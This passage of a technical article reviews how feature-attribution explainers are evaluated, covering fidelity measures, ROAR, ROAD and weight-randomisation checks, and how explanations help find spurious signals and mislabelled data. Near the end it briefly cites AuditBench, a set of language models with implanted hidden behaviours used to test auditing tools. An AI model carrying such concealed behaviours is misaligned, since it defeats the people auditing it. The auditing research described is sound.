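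How to treat joint effects is still an open question. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice that lists only two reasons will give missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

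Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one of them then changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. The machine's two temperature sensors follow the same pattern. The regulation does not specify how to divide joint effects, so a bank that uses Shapley values would need to justify that choice separately.

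### The case that some measures are unreliable

Other researchers think that many disagreements come from faulty measures. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that changing the colour of the replacement pixels changed which explainer ranked first. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, concluded that current measures are not reliable enough for real use. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately absurd attribution, Fake-CAM, that outscored leading explainers on existing measures.

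These findings are compatible with the argument about claims. Shanklin and colleagues accept that reliability matters, but point out that a reliable measure may still test a claim that nobody needs. Their account can explain why comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree, since the two test different claims, but it does little to justify a score that depends on an arbitrary replacement colour. Because a measure can also test the right claim badly, the developer has to choose a claim and then check the measure. There are four main ways to check it.

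### Check for unrealistic inputs

Most fidelity measures run the model on inputs with features removed, and those inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. A drop in the score could mean that the model lost evidence it needed, or only that it performs poorly on unusual inputs.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows the problem in a brain scan. A network correctly finds a tumour in the original image, but changes its answer to "healthy" when patches unrelated to the tumour are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible. Researchers call this kind of systematic shift missingness bias. The paper measures it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean inputs and on inputs with random features removed.

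A quick test of a baseline is to give the model an image that consists only of baseline values. Since the image contains no evidence, every class should get about the same score. When Picard and colleagues tried this with common baselines, the network confidently predicted a class for most of them. They also found that the baselines that removed the most information produced the least realistic images. As an alternative, they generated a baseline for each model by searching for an image that activates none of the features in the network's second-to-last layer. This reduced the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic, but didn't eliminate it.

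A measure can rank explainers consistently and still depend on images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues found that insertion, unlike deletion, ranked explainers in much the same order whatever the baseline. But 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, because insertion starts with an image that is all baseline. They think the rankings are stable because insertion rewards whichever explainer makes the image resemble the training data soonest.

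#### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, make the altered images familiar by training on them. Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most important pixels, for example the top 10%, 30% or 50%, with the average colour.
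3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution.

An experiment with random pixels shows why the third step matters. A network reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information for a much better result, and most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

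Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put all the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed those features, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12. On photographs, three basic methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did much better.

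ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a new model. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. After the developer removes that feature, the new model can learn to use the second, so its accuracy stays high and a correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once all the duplicates are gone. ROAR also scores an explainer over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether a particular explanation is faithful. Finally, it takes a lot of computation. The full experiment needed 540 altered datasets, and the researchers trained five networks for each setting.

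Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic fault in ROAR. Blurring an attribution map without using the model or the image cannot add information about the model, so it should not improve a fidelity score. But blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, although some differences were small.

The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained a network. Its accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one solid rectangle. Neither pattern contains information about the model, but the rectangle destroys more of the bird. Blurring an attribution makes it select larger, more solid areas, so it benefits from the same effect. Grad-CAM was the exception, probably because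 its maps are already coarse.

An example with two pixels shows that ROAR partly measures which pixels are useful for the task, whether or not the original model used them. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second is irrelevant. Depending on the model, an explanation names either the first pixel or the second. Altering the explanations so that they always name the first pixel removes all their information about the model. Their average ROAR score still improves, because the retrained network never sees the pixel that gives the label.

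#### Cheaper corrections

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduces Remove and Debias (ROAD), a method that avoids retraining. ROAD fills each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the image more natural and hides the outline of the removed area, which can otherwise reveal the class, for example if the missing pixels form the shape of a bird.

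With this filling, the ranking of explainers hardly depended on whether the researchers retrained the network. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. ROAD therefore gives similar results to retraining with a fraction of the computation. But agreement with a retraining method does not make ROAD correct, and it also tends to favour blurred maps. In Song and colleagues' tests, blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

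Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs instead of its inputs. They leave the network unchanged and add a layer that rescales and shifts its class scores. They train this layer so that the prediction for an altered input matches the network's prediction for the clean one. For a model with m classes, the layer has only m² + m parameters, which is six for a two-class tumour detector. A developer can add it to a model available only through an online service. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected model had better sufficiency scores than explanations of the original.

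That result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model scores well on sufficiency if its output hardly changes when features are missing, and training the extra layer pushes the model toward this behaviour. The training target stays "tumour" even if the removed patches contained the tumour, so the correction could hide a real loss of evidence. The explanations also describe the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use.

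Even a measure that handles missing features well assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it, but people can deliberately mislead explainers.

### Randomise the model's weights

An explainer can produce convincing maps without using the model. Edge detection, an image filter that marks outlines, gives maps that look like those of several explainers. In experiments by Tomsett and colleagues, it got the best scores on a version of AOPC that removes the least important pixels first. The filter treats large areas of even colour as unimportant, and replacing those areas with the dataset's average colour removes little information.

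The edge map was right in a sense, because the network did not depend much on those areas. But the filter would produce the same map for any network, so it cannot help a developer find what is wrong with a particular one.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. The developer computes an explanation for the trained network, replaces the weights in its last layer with random numbers, and computes the explanation again. The developer then randomises the earlier layers too, one at a time back to the first, recomputing the explanation after each. The explanation should change as the network loses more of what it learned, and a rank correlation or an image-similarity score measures how much it does. In a second version of the test, the developer compares the explanation with one from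 a network trained on shuffled labels, which cannot have learned a real connection between images and classes.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the first test. Guided backpropagation failed it because its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's later layers. Its maps are sharp and look convincing, but they seem to depend more on the image than on what the network has learned.

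Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the test's results depend partly on the task. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, so similar maps would not mean that the explainer ignores the model. When they ran the test on simple tasks they had designed, some of the original conclusions no longer held.

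*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder and colleagues, 2023) raises two further objections. Randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and strong signals from those layers still tend to have a strong effect on the output, so a faithful explanation should change only partly. The paper also shows that uninformative, noisy maps do very well on the test because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other, so ranking explainers by how much their maps change would favour noisy ones.

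The test is most useful for rejecting explainers. If a map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it cannot describe what the network learned, unless the task itself makes the maps similar. But an explainer can pass the test and still be wrong about both networks. The layer-by-layer version requires a model with layers. Pereira and colleagues left randomisation out of their benchmark of tabular data because they consider it more useful for deep networks than for models such as random forests. Shuffling the labels, however, works for any model the developer can retrain.

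### Test on models with known answers

The true explanation is usually unknown, but a developer can build a simple model whose explanation can be read directly. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, and limited each model to ten words per review. They could then see which words mattered to each model, and found that LIME identified over 90% of them on average.

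This is good evidence that LIME can find important features when there are only a few, but weaker evidence that it works on large networks. LIME fits a short weighted sum, and a sparse logistic regression is itself a short weighted sum that a fixed curve converts to a probability, so the explainer already had the right form. The decision trees were a harder test, because the effect of one word in a tree can depend on another. But the researchers measured only whether LIME picked the right words, not whether its weights were correct. A large network may combine thousands of features with small effects that depend on each other, in which case no short list of features would explain it correctly.

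Artificial data make it possible to test explainers on larger models, but such tests can measure plausibility rather than fidelity. Lago and colleagues used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known position. Heatmaps from the explainer Ablation CAM matched the lesion's position much better than those from Eigen CAM. The researchers count this as evidence of plausibility, because a network could detect the lesion from something else in the image.

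A model whose true explanation is known can also be used to test the fidelity measure instead of the explainer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained decision trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree reaches each prediction by checking a few pixels in turn, so they took those pixels as the true explanation. They weighted each pixel by impurity, which the training procedure uses to choose which pixel to check. They scored these explanations on 2,000 further images with four measures from Quantus, and expected perfect scores.

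| Measure | Score they expected | Plain black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

None of the measures gave the expected score, but some of the expectations were unreasonable. Impurity shows how useful a pixel was for building the tree, but it doesn't predict how far one output will fall without that pixel, which is what infidelity tests. A perfect ranking also doesn't always have an AOPC of 1. For the machine with three sensors, the best possible order scores only 0.35. Shanklin and colleagues would say that the measures tested different claims from the one in the explanation.

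Faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the textured one. This change is harder to dismiss, because the researchers defined the explanation in the same way both times and the trees had similar errors. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to unrealistic inputs, since black patches blend into a black background but stand out against a texture. The two trees were different models, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Even so, a developer would be wise to repeat a fidelity test with a second baseline before trusting it on natural images.

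### Test for consistent rankings

Researchers can test whether a fidelity measure is consistent without knowing the true explanation. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a method from psychology that checks whether different examiners give the same people similar marks. In their version, images take the place of the examiners, and explainers take the place of the people being marked. A reliable measure should rank the explainers similarly on most images.

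They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared four explainers and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. They used Krippendorff's alpha to summarise the agreement between images. It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, for AOPC with the average colour as the baseline. The values for Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of removing that pixel alone, were at most 0.18.

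Alpha may be low because the measure is noisy or because different explainers are best for different images. Tomsett and colleagues could not fully separate these two causes. However, when they changed the baseline from the average colour to random colours, alpha fell from 0.48 to 0.22 with the same network, images and explainers, so at least part of the inconsistency came from the measure. In either case, the explainer with the best average score may not be the best one for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from a single network, and advise developers to run the same tests on their own model and data.

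The order of removal mattered even more. Removing the least important pixels first, instead of the most important, reversed the ranking of explainers. This happened partly because some explainers give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the researchers removed those pixels first. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its score. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, the same explainers did better than random.

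*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of these tests and stresses that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be valid. For example, a measure that always ranked the edge detector first would be perfectly consistent but useless. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Hedström and colleagues compared ten fidelity measures. Pixel flipping, which removes single pixels in order of importance, performed best but was still imperfect.

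It also helps to check whether a measure gives consistent scores across models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies one measure, the rank correlation between attributions and the model's behaviour, to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform almost equally well on the same data. SHAP explanations scored between 0.58 and 0.66 for models that predict Californian house prices, and between 0.20 and 0.35 for models that predict wine quality from 11 related chemical measurements. Random attributions scored about 0 in both cases. Scores varied much less between models than between datasets, so a pass mark set on one dataset, such as 0.5, would make little sense on another.

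A measure can also give consistent scores because it repeats the explainer's own procedure. In the 2026 benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, the one-at-a-time method often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on Faithfulness Estimate. The method and the measure both remove single features and record the change in the output, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Among models with an F1 score of 70% to 75%, on inputs that every model classified correctly, the one-at-a-time method averaged 0.91, SHAP 0.45 and LIME 0.20. On Selectivity, where lower scores are better, their averages were nearly the same, at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50.

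*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises against treating any single measure as authoritative, and recommends reporting a diverse set along with any disagreements. This works best when the developer knows which measures should agree. In tests by Tomsett and colleagues, AOPC and Faithfulness Estimate scores for SHAP maps had a correlation of 0.00. These measures could legitimately disagree, because AOPC removes many pixels together and Faithfulness Estimate removes them one at a time. But two versions of AOPC that differed only in the colour used to replace removed pixels also disagreed, with a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP and 0.58 for another explainer, deep Taylor decomposition. This is better evidence that a measure is unreliable, because both versions remove the same pixels to test the same claim.

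## How to look for faults in a model with explanations

An explainer that passes these checks can help a developer find faults in a model. How well this works depends on the kind of fault and on whether the developer already suspects it.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tests whether explanations can reveal a model's faults by using a deliberately bad classifier. The classifier learned to distinguish wolves from huskies from 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" if there wasn't, regardless of the animal.

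The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered both questions again after seeing LIME explanations of the same predictions. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, while the number who named snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

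The conditions favoured finding the fault. The researchers had planted it, snow is easy to see, and both mistakes pointed to snow, which may be why 12 students suspected it before they saw any explanation. The experiment also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

### Faults in the training data

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort faults by whether they come from the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs the model receives in use. They planted faults of all three kinds in image classifiers and tested whether attributions revealed them.

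One fault in the training data was a spurious signal much like the snow. Every bird appeared against the sky, and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network could also tell empty sky from empty bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. An attribution would reveal this by marking the background instead of the animal.

Most of the 15 methods they tested did so. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which did well in the ROAR experiments, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 with a more lenient ideal map, but this is each method's own map of the background without an animal, so the test partly compares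 the method with itself.

Wrong labels are another fault in the training data. An explanation can expose a wrong label only if it differs from the explanation the same picture would get with the right label. Adebayo and colleagues swapped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog pictures. They compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network that had learned the picture with its correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, so a person would see little difference between the maps.

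The maps may still have been faithful. One wrong label barely changes a network trained on many pictures, and the network may use the same parts of a picture however it is labeled. An attribution shows which pixels mattered to a prediction, but the developer needs to know which training examples are suspect.

Influence functions are better suited to finding mislabeled training examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes how to rank examples by self-influence, which is how much the model's error on an example falls when that example gets more weight in training. Extra weight changes little when the label is correct, because many similar examples already support it. When the label is wrong, few similar examples support it, so the model must change more to fit it and the example's self-influence is high. A person then checks the labels of the highest-ranked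 examples.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), influence scores identified over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with less than 1% false positives. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 labels were wrong, a developer would find 90 of them but might also have to check up to 99 correct ones. On chest X-rays, mislabelled examples still had higher scores on average, but the scores separated them less clearly from correctly labelled ones. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that the definition of influence also affected how well the ranking detected wrong labels.

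### Faults in the parameters and in new inputs

A bug in the code can reset some of a trained network's weights to random values. An explanation would reveal this only if it changed along with the weights, and the weight-randomisation checks test whether it does. Adebayo and colleagues found that deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods fail these checks in the same way as guided backpropagation. Developers seldom need an explainer to find this fault, though, because the wrong predictions reveal it.

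A model can also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. Users could notice this from the explanations if they looked abnormal for such inputs. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on small pictures of clothing by comparing maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from networks trained on other images. Gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits looked fairly similar to those from the clothing network, with an SSIM of 0.70. But the rank correlation between their pixel values was only 0.001, so a simple statistic showed a difference that is hard to see.

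*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) builds a warning system on such statistics. The developer computes SHAP or LIME attributions for familiar data and for a new batch, then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If this classifier does clearly better than chance, the model is treating the new data differently, and the features that separate the two sets show how. The method needs no labels for the new data, but it cannot show whether the model's accuracy has fallen.

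### How people used the maps

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use attributions to recognise a faulty model. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

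The median rating for a sound model was 4 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model trained on wrong labels, the median was 1 with gradient maps or integrated gradients and 2 with SmoothGrad. The testers also rejected a model with reset weights and a model that received unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, they relied mainly on the wrong predictions and seldom on the maps.

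The testers were less certain about the model with the spurious background. Their median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, but individual ratings varied widely, and some testers still recommended the model. Most said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, so they noticed the evidence but did not act on it firmly. Most people can judge predictions about dogs for themselves, and the researchers leave open whether people would rely on predictions as much in a field they know nothing about.

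### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues knew which signals they had planted, but a developer who receives a trained model usually lacks this knowledge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They needed models that definitely relied on a particular signal, so they first defined a way to measure that reliance.

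The measure, called the spurious score, uses inputs that lack the signal. The aligned class is the class that the signal accompanies in the training data, and the developer leaves out any input that the model already puts in that class. The developer then adds the signal to the remaining inputs and counts how many switch:

spurious score = (inputs that switch to the aligned class) / (inputs tested)

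Suppose a developer sees a heatmap that highlights a hospital's tag and suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on the tag. The developer pastes the tag into 200 untagged X-rays that the model classifies as normal. The model now classifies 176 of them as pneumonia, so the score is 176/200 = 0.88. The lungs in the images have not changed, so adding the tag must have caused the switches.

This result confirms the suspicion, which the heatmap could not do, because the spurious score does not depend on an explainer. The score does rely on altered images, so the developer should also paste in a blank patch of the same size as a control. If the blank patch switches only 6 of the 200 predictions, the model is responding to the tag itself, but if it switches 170, the model may be responding to any unusual object in that corner.

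Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of their signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. These thresholds provide clear cases for an experiment, but they are not a safety standard. A model that scores 0.4 is in neither group, even though the signal would change 40% of the decisions tested. With 200 images, a score of 0.88 has a margin of error of almost 0.05, so the true value could be on either side of 0.85.

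### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. In the bone-age task, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

For attributions, the researchers calculated the SSIM between pairs of maps in three ways:

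- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of a tagged X-ray with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value means that the explainer finds the tag.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a spurious model's map of an untagged X-ray with a normal model's map of the same X-ray. Someone who has never heard of the tag may only look at untagged X-rays, and a high value means that nothing in the map would worry them.
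- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a tagged X-ray. A high value means that a normal model could appear to rely on the tag.

As a rule of thumb, they treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their averages for bone age.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
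|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag in tagged X-rays, but none reliably marked the blur. Guided backpropagation had the best score for the tag, but its maps also differed least between spurious and normal models. It probably outlines the tag whether or not the model uses it, which would fit its failure in the weight-randomisation checks.

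The other methods also gave false alarms. Normal models ignored the tag, but their maps of tagged X-rays still had an SSIM of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map that marks only the tag. In the dog-breed task, the gradient maps of normal models matched the ideal map better than those of spurious models, at 0.76 against 0.71.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, but by their rule of thumb, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for the two kinds of model. A developer could still do little with that difference, because they would have no normal model to compare against and an untagged X-ray contains no tag to mark. It would also help to know how much the maps of two normal models differ when their training starts from different random weights.

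When the researchers tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it was less prone to false alarms. But when they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also tried an automatic method that looks for concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

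Influence functions also helped only if the developer knew to start from a tagged X-ray. The most influential training examples for such an X-ray were more often tagged if the model relied on the tag, but they also more often belonged to the correct class, which could give the developer false confidence in a bad model.

### The 200-person study

To see whether people could detect the fault in practice, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals, and told the others nothing. The table shows the median ratings.

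| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led participants who were unaware of the signal to clearly reject the spurious model. SmoothGrad and TCAV caused some doubt, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3. With influential examples, the median rating was 3 in every condition, so they did not help people distinguish good models from bad ones.

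Among participants who knew about possible signals, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious model. A score for a named concept may be easier to act on than a highlighted area on a map. But TCAV users rated the spurious model only one point below the normal one, and TCAV can help only if someone thinks to test the right concept.

### Why a marked signal is weak evidence

Researchers still disagree about how well attributions reveal spurious signals. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) calls this use of attributions "well established" and treats repair as the open problem. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that the false alarms in the 2022 study are part of a wider problem.

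In one experiment, networks learned to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not help to predict the class. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their ROC AUC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common in both classes.

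The attribution maps hardly reflected this. When a test photograph had a watermark, its pixels received about twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. Their importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or had been equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a similar pattern.

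In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an attribution method marked a photographer's watermark in a network's pictures of horses, and the watermark turned out to be a spurious signal. When Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, it also marked the watermark for networks without this fault. The 2019 attribution map pointed to a real fault, but it might have looked much the same if the network had not had one.

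The difference between networks that relied on the watermark and those trained on the balanced version was small but consistently in the expected direction, so the maps contained some information about the fault, even if nobody could have seen it in a single map.

### The case that explanations contain hidden evidence

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, had already made a similar point in reply to the 2022 study. They tested its three measures on invented explainers and found that the measures barely separated a perfect heatmap from random noise. The perfect heatmap scored 1.00 on the known-signal measure and the noise scored 0.97, while both scored about 0.99 on the other two. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so a developer cannot use them to compare different types of explainer.

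As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to classify explanations as coming from a spurious or a normal model. The explainer divergence score (EDS) is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from models it has not seen before, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The perfect heatmap scored 0.82 and the random one 0.51.

The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier and from the other 30 of each to test it.

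With flat shapes, the EDS was between 0.72 and 0.83 for integrated gradients, between 0.80 and 0.89 for influential training examples, and between 0.71 and 0.74 for a method that extracts concepts. With 3D shapes, integrated gradients scored between 0.99 and 1.00, while the other two methods scored between 0.57 and 0.87. The classifier detected the fault from heatmaps of 3D shapes with at least 98% accuracy, even when the images lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. A person would not recognise anything in these heatmaps as a warning.

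The result shows that explanations can contain evidence of a fault that people cannot see. It does not give developers a way to find an unknown fault, because the classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labeled spurious or normal, and the test models had the same signal. A developer who does not suspect the tag cannot build such a training set. The two 2022 studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because one measured what people could notice and the other measured what a trained classifier could extract.

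### Newer methods and results

Some methods try to use this hidden evidence by examining many explanations together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps into clusters. If one cluster contains hundreds of maps that mark the same corner, a person can check that corner for a signal nobody had suspected. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings of three models across a dataset. Both methods show where to look for a signal, but not whether it is spurious.

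Explanations have also located a planted signal in sound recordings. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added coughs to all the "happy" recordings in an emotional speech collection. A model trained on the altered recordings identified "happy" with a ROC AUC of 0.94, against 0.76 for one trained on the originals. The explainer repeatedly silenced short stretches of each recording and fitted a random forest, a surrogate made of many decision trees, to the model's outputs. The explainer separated the coughs from the rest of the recording with an average AUC of 0.92.

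Bolaños and colleagues argue that such explanations would reveal the fault to a developer unaware of it. This seems plausible, because a cough is easy to recognise once the explanation highlights it, but they did not test the claim on people. In their example, the explanation of the original model gave the most weight to the word "great". It also gave some weight to the cough, although that model had never learned to connect coughs with happiness. A developer who saw only this smaller peak might have wrongly concluded that the model had the fault.

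Their benchmark also adds to the doubts about using fidelity scores to choose an explainer for debugging. On recordings of drums, SHAP ranked first on a fidelity measure that silences the most important segments, but it was the worst at locating the drum hits that the model had to count.

A developer can also begin with the data instead of an explainer. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns as small programs, such as a check for negation. Statistical tests kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. *UNMASK* then used a language model to edit each pattern out of real examples while preserving their meaning, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. This is the reverse of the spurious score, which adds the signal.

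They applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It increased the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it. So a strong correlation in the training data is a reason to test whether a model uses it, but doesn't prove that it does.

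The method cannot find signals that are hard to express as a simple program, such as topic or style. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect could be too large. In a check of 100 edited examples, the original label was still correct for 94.

Most of this evidence comes from planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help an AI agent investigate the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on implanted behaviours can depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether these results apply to natural ones.

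A direct test can sometimes reveal naturally occurring faults without an explainer. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays. Some COVID-19 classifiers performed as well as before, which suggests that they had relied on something outside the lungs. The test does not show what that was, but an explanation could help find it.

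### A procedure for testing a suspected signal

A developer can combine explanations with direct tests in five steps. In this example, they suspect that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital's tag.

1. Form a hypothesis that names both the signal and the class it favours, such as "the tag makes the model predict pneumonia". Ideas can come from doctors, from records of how the hospital collected the data, from the model's mistakes or from clusters of similar maps.
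2. Choose inputs that contain the suspected signal. Tagged X-rays of healthy patients are especially useful, because the tag and the lungs point to different answers. If the model calls these patients ill more often than healthy patients without a tag, the suspicion grows.
3. Explain the model's score for pneumonia, the class that the tag would favour. With TCAV, test the tag itself as a concept. With influence functions, start from a tagged X-ray and check whether the most influential training examples also have tags.
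4. Intervene by adding the tag to X-rays that lack it and calculating the spurious score, with a blank patch as a control. Then cover the tag on X-rays that have it and see whether the predictions change back.
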